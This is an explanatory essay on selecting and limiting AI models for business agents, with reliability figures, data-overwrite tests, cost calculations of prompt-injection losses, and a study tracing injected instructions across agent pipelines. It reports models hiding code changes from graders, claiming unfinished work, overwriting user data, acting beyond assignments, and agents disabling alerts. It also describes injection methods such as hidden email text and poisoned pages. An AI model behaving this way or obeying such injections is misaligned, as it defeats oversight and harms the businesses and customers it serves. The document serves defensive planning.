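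Wrong argument values produce no error message. *More Vulnerable than You Think* reports that agents often corrected a wrong choice of tool, and that such errors lowered task success by less than 8 per cent. Invented argument values mostly lowered it by more than 12 per cent, because the agents continued with whatever came back. If the mailbox agent invents an order number that happens to exist, the lookup returns another customer's order, and nothing in the result indicates a mistake. Even if the agent detects the mistake later, it can't always repair the damage, because it may already have refunded the wrong customer.

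### The same task twenty times

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and ran every task 20 times. The simulated customers were cooperative but gave some facts only when asked, so an agent that guessed could easily go wrong. The researchers checked the simulated company's records after each run. An agent failed if it had changed the wrong order, missed a required change or made an extra one, even if its reply sounded good.

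| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 completed almost half of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every run had been independent and every task equally hard, that figure would have been only about 0.03 per cent, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. The retailer could find many of those tasks by testing and pass them to an employee.

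The smaller Qwen model is less predictable. It completed 89.4 per cent of tasks at least once, but on about 78 per cent of all tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A company that tested it once on each task would learn little about which tasks are safe to give it. Retries would help only if a program could recognise a failed run and undo it, but many failed runs in the study ended normally after making valid changes to the records.

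Opus 5 leads Qwen by 15 points on a single run, but it completed more than four times as many tasks on every run. The models come from different makers and differ in training as well as size, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from size. Li and colleagues also report that agents they trained in the simulation could compete with leading models on the same benchmark, which again suggests that specialised training can partly make up for smaller size.

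Scores of this kind depend on the number of repeats, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) runs each task five times on τ-bench, another simulation of customer service. A model with a steady 90 per cent chance of success on each run would get a task right in all five runs 59 per cent of the time, but in all 20 runs only 12 per cent.

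### Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

For the retailer, the practical choice is between two models that Anthropic released within weeks of each other. The results Anthropic gave for them, as the Free Press Journal reported, look different when restated as failures:

| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 completed | Sonnet 5.5 completed | Haiku's failures for each of Sonnet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 39.2% | 70.6% | 2.1 |
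| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | 72.4% | 83.9% | 1.7 |

A small difference per step could produce the larger gap. If every Terminal-Bench task took 20 independent steps, Haiku's score would imply 95.4 per cent reliability per step and Sonnet's 98.3 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real tasks vary in length and agents can recover from mistakes. But they show why Haiku may seem nearly as good as Sonnet at a three-step refund and much worse at administering a server. Anthropic recommends Sonnet or Opus for complex coding by agents.

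A higher-tier model doesn't always score better. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. That is below Sonnet 5.5, which is half the price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 per cent. The choice of small model can also matter more than the choice of tier. On OSWorld, Haiku 5.5 led OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, by 23.5 points, while Sonnet led Haiku by 11.5 points.

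Haiku 5.5 failed 60.8 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, which shows how often a company would have to finish or redo its work, but not how often it would cause damage. Vals AI describes an earlier version of the benchmark as 89 tasks in a sandboxed terminal, ranging from training models to administering systems. An agent can fail a task by giving up, running out of time, writing a buggy program or deleting the wrong directory, and all of these count equally as failures. On a real server, the deletion would matter most and giving up would hardly matter. A pass doesn't prove that an agent did no damage either, unless the test also checks for unwanted changes.

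### Tests of data destruction

In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes a test that comes closer to measuring damage. The agent has to complete a difficult task in an environment where the testers have planted a user's changes and data, in places where the agent could overwrite them. One score records whether the agent avoided overwriting them. The other requires it to avoid overwriting them and complete the task correctly. If both scores are shares of tasks, the outcomes divide as follows:

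| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task and spared the data | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |
| Spared the data but didn't complete the task correctly | 44% | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Overwrote data | 12% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Model generation can't explain the differences among Sol, Terra and Luna. From Sol to Luna, clean successes fell by 12 points and overwriting rose by 10, while failures that left the data intact hardly changed. In this test, at least, the cheaper model's extra failures were mostly destructive.

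Luna overwrote data in 27 per cent of the tests, but the testers had placed the data so that agents would be likely to destroy it, so the rate in ordinary jobs would probably be lower. Luna overwrote data about 1.6 times as often as Sol, and this ratio is more useful than the rate.

Sol overwrote data about 1.4 times as often as GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, though it completed as many tasks. GPT-5.5's lower rate may be partly due to its prompt, because OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be cautious in this evaluation, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such instructions. According to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to cause data loss.

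In the same card, the larger models were no better at asking users to confirm risky actions on a computer. For financial transactions, Sol and Terra scored 0.98 and Luna scored 1.00. OpenAI gives the models a written policy on which actions need confirmation. The results of the two tests probably differ because a payment is easy to recognise as covered by the policy, whereas an agent has to notice for itself that someone else has edited a file. The retailer can therefore write "ask before any refund above $50" into the instructions instead of relying on a small model to work out which refunds are unusual.

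### Mistakes that stronger models make

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes per step, but companies tend to give it longer tasks. A model that gets 95 per cent of steps right makes an average of 0.2 mistakes in a four-step task, the same as a model that gets 99 per cent right makes in a 20-step task. A retailer that replaces Haiku with Opus and then asks it to reconcile a month of refunds, instead of answering one email, may get as many mistakes per task as before. Each mistake can also do more harm, because more work builds on an early error in a long task.

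Wrong results from a stronger model may also be harder to recognise. The clean endings that Li and colleagues observed are one reason to expect this, and the rising share of incorrect values in the larger Qwen model is weak evidence for it. When Anthropic tested its models on factual questions, Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. That comparison is between generations, but it shows how a better model can make more false statements if it answers questions that the older one declined.

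Anthropic also saw Claude hide code changes from the automated system grading its work during some training exercises. Anthropic later asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of these sessions. The summaries mentioned the hidden changes 96.2 per cent of the time, so an employee relying on them would have missed the other 3.8 per cent.

Anthropic also simulated about 4,100 sessions and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including claims to have finished work that wasn't done. Opus 5.5, the stronger model, did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight. But Sonnet was slightly less likely to find a ready-made answer on the computer and use it without telling the user. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that stronger models hide their mistakes, but it does mean that a company can't take a fluent account of completed work as proof that the work is right, whichever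 model wrote it.

### Which checks catch which mistakes

The retailer can put three kinds of check between the model and its customers. A format check compares each tool call with the tool's description and rejects calls with unknown tools, missing arguments or values of the wrong type. A permission check, also ordinary code, tests whether the agent may take this action on this record. A human reviewer reads the proposed action before the agent takes it.

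| Mistake | Format check | Permission check | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool that doesn't exist | catches it | has nothing to check | has nothing to review |
| Pays the same refund again | misses it | catches it if the rule is one refund per item | catches it if the order history is on screen |
| Makes up an order number | misses it if the format is right | catches it if the order isn't the sender's | catches it by comparing it with the email |
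| Promises the sample reply's three days | misses it | misses it | catches it only by knowing the bank's times |
| Repeats a failed lookup | misses it | catches it if the code limits repeats | sees only a delay |
| Refunds a cancelled card | misses it | misses it unless someone recorded the cancellation | catches it by reading the whole thread |
| Overwrites a colleague's change | misses it | catches it if the tool refuses to save over a newer version | catches it by comparing versions |

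Format checks take little compute and help small models in particular. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) concludes that small models with explicit tool descriptions and strict checks frequently match or beat larger ones at calling functions. A rejected call also returns an error message, which gives the agent a chance to recover. But a format check accepts any order number in the right format, even if it is the wrong one, so it misses the errors that larger models reduced least in *More Vulnerable than You Think*.

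Permission checks catch more of the expensive mistakes, but only if someone has already written the relevant rule. The retailer probably has no rule about a card that a customer mentioned nine emails ago. A reviewer can catch that mistake, but only by reading all nine emails. Even at 30 seconds per review, checking 10,000 messages a day would take about 83 hours of work, or ten full-time employees. At that volume, Sonnet costs only $313.50 a day more than Haiku, so using Haiku and paying people to check everything would cost far more than using Sonnet. Reviewing only the refunds above $50 might take one employee part of the morning.

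## Deciding which models may touch sensitive systems

Suppose the kitchenware retailer also wants an agent to help look after its customer database. Two common precautions both sound sensible here, but they conflict. One is to use the best model on the market, because the database is where a mistake or a hijacking would do the most harm. The other is to use the weakest model that can do the job, because a stronger one could do more damage with the same access.

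### Two rules that conflict

The resistance rule gives the most resistant model to the agents with the most access. OpenClaw's advice is a version of it, using tier and generation as a guide to resistance. The rule makes sense if three things are true:

- The main dangers are strangers who write to the agent and the model's own slips.
- Some models obey strangers less often and slip less often, and a buyer can tell which ones.
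- Such a model doesn't bring a new danger as large as the ones it reduces.

The minimum-capability rule gives each agent the least capable model that does its task. Its premises are different:

- A model may exceed what its user authorised even if nobody attacks it.
- The harm it then does depends on what it is able to do with its access.
- More capable models don't behave so much better that their good conduct outweighs their extra ability.

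Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) provides evidence for the last premise. It describes Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that its conduct came closest to what its developers intended. Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was more capable, worked more autonomously and was better at getting around restrictions.

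Both statements can be true because a model does harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, and Anthropic assesses the two separately. If an older model tries to bypass a block in four tasks out of 1,000 and succeeds a quarter of the time, it gets past the block once. A newer model that tries twice and succeeds both times gets past the block twice, although it behaves better.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's analogy that a careful, experienced mountaineering guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the skilled guide leads them up harder climbs. Part of the danger therefore comes from the work people give the guide. This complicates the resistance rule, because a company that follows it gives its best model the most dangerous work.

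This evidence covers only harmful actions that a model takes by itself inside a powerful organisation, such as tampering with safety research. Anthropic's assessment left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The minimum-capability rule raises the risk of mistakes. In OpenAI's test of data destruction, the cheapest of three models overwrote users' data most often. The rule usually raises the risk from outside attackers too, because cheaper models from the same maker tend to follow injected instructions more often.

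The resistance rule therefore covers attackers and slips, while the minimum-capability rule covers misconduct by the model itself. A company that follows only the resistance rule has to assume that its best model will behave. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had disclosed several cases of misconduct by their most advanced models, so no company should trust the top tier by default.

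The rules conflict less often than they seem to, because a less capable model can be more resistant to attack. Haiku 5.5, for example, resisted Gray Swan's attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. For a narrow task, a company may be able to find a model that is hard to hijack and no more capable than the job requires. If it can't, it has to compare the savings from using a better model with the savings from giving the model less access.

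### An illustrative calculation

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for comparing whole systems built on language models, put the expected cost of a request at

$$C = C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k$$

The first three terms are the costs of running the model, repeating failed attempts and human review. Each $p_k$ is the chance of one kind of failure, such as a refund issued in error, and $L_k$ is the damage from that failure. A provider's price list covers only the first term. For an agent with broad access, the last term can be far larger than the rest.

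In this illustrative example, an agent receives ten hostile messages a month, and the company can choose between two models. Each message has a 3.1 per cent chance of working against the less resistant model. This is the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's figures, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). For the more resistant model, the assumed chance is 0.2 per cent. Each success costs the company $200,000 with the agent's present access, or $5,000 if the company removes most of that access.

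The expected monthly loss is the number of messages times the chance of success times the harm:

| Access | Less resistant model | More resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Full, $200,000 per success | $62,000 | $4,000 |
| Restricted, $5,000 per success | $1,550 | $100 |

If the agent keeps its full access, the better model saves $58,000 a month. Restricting the weaker model's access instead saves more and cuts the loss to $1,550. Doing both is safest, but with access restricted, the better model saves only another $1,450, which may be less than its extra price. Moving the mailbox agent from Haiku to Sonnet, for example, would cost about $9,400 more a month.

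Upgrading divides the loss by 15.5, the ratio of the two success rates, while restricting divides it by 40, the ratio of the two harms. Restricting reduces the loss more whenever it cuts the harm per success by a larger factor than upgrading cuts the success rate. In this example, that requires bringing the harm per success below about $12,900.

The table leaves out the cost of having employees finish any tasks the restricted agent no longer can. Restricting the weaker model saves $2,450 a month more than upgrading it, so upgrading would be the better choice if that work cost more than $2,450 a month plus the better model's extra price.

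### What would change the answer

The average loss doesn't show how likely the company is to suffer a loss it wouldn't survive. Suppose that one in every 100 successful attacks on the agent with full access exposes the whole customer database and puts the company out of business. With 120 hostile messages a year, the chance of this is about 3.7 per cent a year with the less resistant model and 0.24 per cent with the more resistant one. If the owners will accept no more than 0.1 per cent, neither model is good enough.

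Abbas and colleagues put a price on a mistaken refund, but for severe harms such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data they set a maximum probability that applies regardless of savings elsewhere. If the retailer relied only on the model's resistance to meet the owners' limit, it would need one that obeyed fewer than one hostile message in 1,200. It could meet the limit with either model if it removed the agent's access to the rest of the database.

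If all the messages come from one persistent attacker who stops after 15 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 20.0 per cent for Sol and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Restricting access is still the better choice, because it cuts the expected loss from $40,000 to $1,000 for Sol and from $4,000 to $100 for Opus 5.

But an attacker who finds an email that works can send it again the next day. If it worked on 20 days before anyone noticed, at $5,000 a day, the restricted agent would lose $100,000. Its expected loss would be $20,000, five times that of the more resistant model with full access, assuming an attacker could take at most $200,000 through that model. A daily limit on refunds therefore protects the retailer only if, when the agent reaches it, someone finds out why before the next day's allowance becomes available.

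The success rates may also be wrong. As TechRepublic noted about OpenAI's figures, such percentages describe attacks in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Haiku 4.5's rate was more than eight times as high in one test as in another. If the true rate were eight times the assumed 0.2 per cent, losses from the better model with full access would be $32,000 a month instead of $4,000.

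Restricting access is the safer choice when nobody knows the true rate. Even if all ten hostile messages worked every month, the restricted agent would lose $50,000, which is less than the weaker model loses with full access at its measured rate. The number of hostile messages is also a guess, but changing it scales all four figures in the table equally, so their order stays the same.

The estimate of harm can also be wrong. A forgotten password on the retailer's server would let a hijacked agent bypass the restriction and do the full $200,000 of damage. If that happened in more than about 4 per cent of successful attacks, the restricted agent with the weaker model would cost the retailer more than the unrestricted agent with the better model. The case for restricting access depends on the restriction nearly always holding, so someone has to test it.

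### A procedure

The calculation suggests that a company should reduce an agent's access before it chooses a model, because the benefit depends less on uncertain success rates. It can then use the resistance rule to set a minimum standard for the model and the minimum-capability rule to set a maximum. The possibility of ruin is a reason to keep a person in charge of anything the company can't undo. In order, the steps are:

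1. Grade the system by the worst outcome its access allows. Three sensitivity levels are enough for most companies: low if someone can cheaply undo any damage, medium if the damage has a known limit, and high if it has neither a remedy nor a limit.
2. List every source of text that an outsider can influence.
3. Remove the access that the task doesn't need, then grade the system again.
4. Require evidence that the model resists injected instructions in the kind of work the agent will do.
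5. Set a ceiling on the model's capability, or on how much it can do before someone checks.
6. Require approval for irreversible actions.

The procedure can also end with a decision not to use an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading rules out the database agent and probably the refund tool. The guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. Their limit is a good default for a company that hasn't yet worked through the procedure.

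For the third step, it helps to ask what the agent could finish without anyone else's decision. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the most consequential such outcome the "maximum completed effect". An agent that can only draft a $5,000 refund has a smaller maximum completed effect than one that can issue $50. But OpenAI points out that even if someone approves an outgoing message, the agent has still read any sensitive records it used and might disclose them by another route. The retailer therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

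The timing of permission checks also matters. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a support agent looks up customers' accounts using permissions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling add-on. The agent keeps using its old permissions, and the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the account system had checked each request separately, the add-on would have been much less useful to the attacker.

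The evidence a company needs in the fourth step grows with the possible harm. If it sends an agent $n$ realistic attacks and none works, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below roughly $3/n$. Suppose the agent receives ten hostile messages a month, and the company will accept an expected monthly loss of $4,000 from them. If each successful attack costs $200,000, the company needs to see about 1,500 test attacks fail in a row. If each costs $5,000, about 40 are enough. Both figures assume that the test attacks are independent and as good as the real ones, which is hard to arrange.

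Published results can supply some of this evidence if they cover the right kind of work. According to Schneier on Security, prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but blocking works much better in specific cases.

In the fifth step, a limit on autonomy is usually easier to maintain than a limit on capability. A 2025 rule allowing only Haiku models would now admit the much more capable Haiku 5.5, while a limit of five tool calls per email would still mean the same thing. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with little access and autonomy, expanding them as evaluations justify it, and reducing them after failures.

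Limits on amounts don't cover everything that needs approval in the sixth step. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent needs the service to continue, so it tries to renew the subscription. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but by renewing, the agent would sign a contract for the company, and nobody gave it that job. An employee would probably have asked first, and ordinary invoice software would have stopped.

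The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents should agree before any of them takes a moderately risky action, and that a person should also approve the riskiest ones. Agreement between agents can catch random mistakes, but it protects less well against injected instructions, because attacks that work on one model often work on others, and agents that share a model also share its weaknesses.

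### The procedure applied to three agents

The coding agent in this table fixes bugs in the retailer's online shop. The database administrator's agent looks for slow queries and suggests improvements.

| Step | Mailbox agent | Coding agent | Database administrator's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity level before any cuts | high: uncapped refunds, every customer's address | high: its code reaches every customer | high: every customer record |
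| Untrusted input | every email and attachment | outside packages, bug reports, web pages | text that customers typed into records, error logs, web pages |
| Access to remove | command line, other customers' orders, refunds above $50 each or $5,000 a day | live systems, stored passwords, open internet, merging code | live data, backups, its own activity logs |
| Evidence about the model | injection results for tool calls | injection results for coding, tests of data destruction | injection results for tool calls, tests of data destruction |
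| Ceiling | small model, five tool calls per email | strong model in a disposable environment with a time limit | strong model that proposes changes but can't make them |
| Approval by a person | refunds above $50, refunds to a new card | new packages, merging, releases | every change to the live database |

With the cuts in place, the mailbox agent drops to medium sensitivity, and Haiku 5.5 is a reasonable choice for it. In Gray Swan's tool-calling scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Haiku in 4.0 per cent of cases. With refunds limited to $5,000 a day, one such attacker a day would cost the retailer at most $200 on average. Sonnet costs $313.50 a day more than Haiku at this volume. Even if Sonnet never obeyed an injected instruction, the losses it prevented would cover that difference only if the retailer faced more than one and a half such attackers a day. Sonnet might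 still be worth the money because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

The coding agent needs a strong model because weak ones can't do much of the work. In a similar case in OpenAI's guide, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. Text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block both, and the agent can propose its fix but not merge it. A hijacked agent could still waste time or propose harmful code, and a capable model might hide the harm well. But the code wouldn't reach customers unless a reviewer missed the problem.

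The database agent reads text written by strangers, because much of what is in the database came from customers. One of them could type an injected instruction into a delivery note, and the agent might read it a year later while investigating a slow query. The retailer can avoid most of this risk by giving the agent a copy of the database with invented customers. Query speeds depend mainly on the amount and distribution of the data, so the copy has to resemble the original in those respects.

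This agent only proposes changes, so a strong model's extra ability does less harm and gives the administrator better suggestions. The protection depends on what the administrator sees before approving. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data will go. For a deletion, the administrator would need to see the exact command and the number of rows it would remove.

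Approval is harder to arrange if the database fails at three in the morning. The retailer could let the agent take a few easily reversible actions without approval, such as stopping a query that has run for an hour, and wake the administrator for everything else.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta takes a different approach, in which the choice of model plays no part. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in a session:

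- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have "another reliable means of validation". Meta proposed the rule as an interim measure until researchers can reliably make models detect and refuse injected instructions.

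The retailer's original mailbox agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and sends money and replies. The retailer could accept email only from people it trusts, but a support mailbox has to accept email from strangers. It could remove the order lookup and have the agent answer only general questions about returns. Or it could keep the lookup and have an employee approve each refund and reply, which would take dozens of hours of work a day at 10,000 messages a day.

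The phrase about validation may offer a solution. Before each refund, ordinary code could check that the order belongs to the sender, that the courier delivered it, that nobody has refunded the item already and that the amount is below $50. The code can't check whether the teapot is really cracked, but any customer can already lie about that, so an attacker would gain little more from a successful injection than from a false complaint. This comes close to the principle David C endorsed, that the agent should have only the sender's privileges. The replies need their own limit, such as letting the agent write only to the sender and see only that sender's orders.

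OpenClaw disagrees with Meta about model choice, which OpenClaw calls the "first and cheapest layer" of protection. It recommends hard limits for any blast radius the owner "would not accept on a bad day". For a chatbot that summarises web pages, a resistant model may be all the protection the owner wants. Both sources agree that the model isn't enough for the refund tool. OpenClaw also suggests having an agent without dangerous tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. An injected instruction could survive in the summary, so the retailer would do better to have the reading agent fill in fixed fields, such as order number and type of complaint.

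Meta's rule addresses only prompt injection, and Meta states that it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent changes live systems with little human involvement but satisfies the rule because filters admit only material from trusted authors. That agent could still delete the wrong table or, without being told to, use a password it found.

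For an agent of that kind, the choice of model matters again, and the two rules from the start of this section conflict, because a stronger model should make fewer mistakes but could do more damage if it misbehaved. In published tests, ordinary failures are much more common than serious misconduct. Opus 5 failed a third of the time on simulated business tasks, while OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct in about one in 740 of GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated coding tasks. These tests are too different for an exact comparison, and most ordinary failures do little harm, but the gap is large enough to favour the stronger model for most trusted-input work, with a limit on how long it runs unattended.

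Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it enters internal systems. The database agent could look up an error message this way before it examines the database. However, any injected instruction it read on the web would still be in its context. Cutting off communication would stop the agent from sending data to an attacker but not from deleting data, so the retailer would also have to remove the agent's permission to change records.

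### Approving a configuration

The company has to decide exactly what its approval covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises companies to approve a configuration rather than a model name. An entry such as "Haiku 5.5: approved for customer data" would cover the mailbox agent, which calls two narrow tools. It would also cover an agent that clicks through the payment provider's website, although attacks on Haiku succeeded about six times as often there in Gray Swan's tests.

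For the mailbox agent, the approval could read as follows:

| Part of the configuration | What the retailer approves |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | `claude-haiku-5-5`, called directly from Anthropic |
| Settings | medium effort, five tool calls per email |
| Prompt | version 12 of the standing instructions |
| Tools | order lookup, refund, reply to sender |
| Permissions | the sender's own orders, $50 per refund, $5,000 a day |
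| Data sources | customer emails, order records, the returns policy |

This approval no longer applies if a developer gives the agent a new tool or the retailer raises the daily limit to $50,000 for the Christmas season, even though the model is the same. Lowering the limit to $2,000 needs no review, because every possible loss becomes smaller. The retailer can write down such exceptions in advance, so people don't have to choose between waiting for a review and ignoring the process.

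Some changes come from suppliers. OpenAI gives the example of a connector (a component that links an agent to another service) that can only read data until an update lets it write. It recommends keeping the new action switched off until its owner has reviewed it. If the retailer's approval lists tools only by name, an update like this could let the agent edit orders while the approval still looked current. The approval therefore has to list each action a tool permits.

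An agent's access can also become more dangerous without any change to the agent. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. A fixed date for reviewing the approval would give someone a chance to notice how much had come to depend on the agent.

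OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment, if the change could affect its impact. Switching the agent to a new model should also prompt a review.

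## Routers, fallbacks and sub-agents that change which model does the work

The retailer's approval covers Haiku 5.5 with two narrow tools. But the mailbox agent sends about three requests per email, and software between the agent and the provider can pass any of them to a different model. A company might install a router to save money or a fallback to keep the service running. An agent might also hand part of its work to cheaper sub-agents.

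### Routers

A router reads each request and picks a model for it. Suppose the retailer had approved Sonnet 5.5 for the mailbox, which costs $330 a day for 10,000 messages. A developer then adds a router that sends the 80 per cent of messages that look easy to Haiku, and the daily bill falls to about $79.

An attacker's email can look easy too. "My teapot arrived cracked, please refund order 4471" looks like a routine request for this mailbox, even if white text underneath it contains an attack. Senders write the text that the router judges, so they have some control over which model reads it. If a router sent 80 per cent of hostile emails to GPT-5.6 Luna at random and the rest to Sol, the Gray Swan success rate for 15 attempts would average about 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Sol alone. An attacker who has learned to write easy-looking emails would have all of them sent to Luna.

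Abbas and colleagues argue that a router is also a safety policy, because it determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request receives. They recommend routing by the severity of a possible failure as well as by difficulty, and allowing a task to move to a stronger model partway through. In their customer-support example, an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing it.

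In the mailbox, the cheap route could therefore keep the order lookup but drop the refund tool. Removing the tool is easy to forget because the tool list is sent in the same request as the model ID, and a router that rewrites only the ID leaves the refund tool attached. If an email turned out to need a refund, the program would start again on the approved model with the original email.

### Fallbacks

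A fallback sends a request to another model when the first fails to answer. On 25 October 2026, Anthropic reported half an hour of elevated errors across five models, from Mythos 5.1 down to Haiku 5.5, according to the engineering blog Tech Trenches. A fallback from Opus to Sonnet to Haiku on the same service could have hit the same fault three times. Using several vendors helps, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September.

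If an outage begins just after Haiku looks up order 4471, the fallback resends the conversation to GPT-6 Luna with the refund tool attached, and Luna decides whether to give the refund although the retailer has never tested it on this job. If the program instead restarts the whole task after a refund has gone out, Luna receives only the customer's email and may issue a second one, unless the payment code allows only one refund per item.

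The retailer can avoid changing the model by calling the same snapshot through a second host. Tech Trenches describes how Brightwave, whose agents process billions of tokens a day, can reach the same Sonnet model through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex. Hosts fail differently. During Anthropic's 2025 faults, misrouting affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18 per cent on Bedrock. The retailer would still have to test the second host and add it to the approval, because its serving layer is different.

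Safeguards, as well as outages, can trigger fallbacks. In Anthropic's products, a filter could pass a request meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. An attacker might try to exploit this by adding a paragraph about malware to an email, so that the filter sends it to a model the attacker already knows how to fool. The agent would receive an ordinary answer with no error message. An email that trips a safeguard is a poor candidate for an automatic refund, so the program should reduce the agent's access at that point, but it can't do that unless it detects that a different model answered.

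### Sub-agents

If a customer complains about six deliveries and attaches six courier reports as PDFs, a main agent running on Opus might give each report to a Haiku sub-agent. Each sub-agent needs only its PDF, but if the software copies the main agent's set-up, every sub-agent also gets the order lookup and the refund tool. An instruction hidden in one report then reaches a cheaper model that can issue refunds.

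OpenClaw warns its users about two settings. Its Gmail integration opens a separate session for each message, which keeps one customer's text out of another's conversation, but the agent in that session still has all its tools and file permissions. Messaging between agents is on by default, and leaving the list of permitted pairs empty allows every pair to exchange messages instead of blocking them all.

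### The kill-chain canary study

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tested what happens to an injected instruction as it passes from one agent to another. A kill chain is the series of steps an attack must complete, and the canary here was a unique marker inside each injected instruction. The instruction told the agent to send a report to the attacker's address. A program searched every tool call for the marker and recorded how far it got:

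- **Exposed:** the marker appeared in something an agent read.
- **Persisted:** an agent wrote it into shared memory.
- **Relayed:** a second agent read it from there.
- **Executed:** it appeared in an outgoing tool call.

The study had 950 runs with five models, including 256 runs without an attack and 186 with PDFs or audio transcripts. In the scenario closest to a sub-agent, one agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and another wrote a report from it. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat carried the marker through all four stages in every run. GPT-5-mini saved it in three of 20 runs, and the attack succeeded in all three. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each read the poisoned page 20 times and never saved the marker.

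The other scenarios placed the instruction elsewhere. These are the attacks that succeeded without added defences:

| Where the instruction was, or what it asked for | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page summarised for a second agent | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Result of a tool call | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
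| Record already in memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Request to gain higher privileges first | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek obeyed every instruction in a tool result but none in a stored record, so a company that had tested only stored records would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

A hijacked agent could also finish its real task, sending one report to the supervisor and another to the attacker. Someone who checked only whether the supervisor's report had arrived would have missed the attack. Counting outgoing messages would have been more useful, because GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 reports in compromised runs and 0.57 in clean ones. The retailer's program could apply the same check by allowing only one reply per email.

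Wang then tried three defences: a keyword filter on writes to memory, a second model that screened outgoing tool calls, and tags around untrusted documents. None of them, alone or together, stopped any of the web-page or tool-result attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. According to Wang, each defence was applied at the wrong point. The screening model, for instance, checked the agent's outgoing calls, but the attack's instruction arrived in the agent's input.

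That explanation doesn't work for the keyword filter. An agent does write to memory in the web-page scenario, so the filter should have had an opportunity to block the attack. The filter also stopped every attack in the PDF runs. Wang then describes it as effective on every surface in the study, which contradicts the earlier result.

### Whether the pipeline or the model stopped the attacks

Wang concludes that safety from injection depends on the pipeline's architecture, not the model's capability. The table above fits this conclusion poorly, because when Wang kept the two-agent pipeline the same and changed the model, the success rate went from 100 per cent to zero. Wang also calls model choice "the highest-leverage safety decision" in the paper's discussion.

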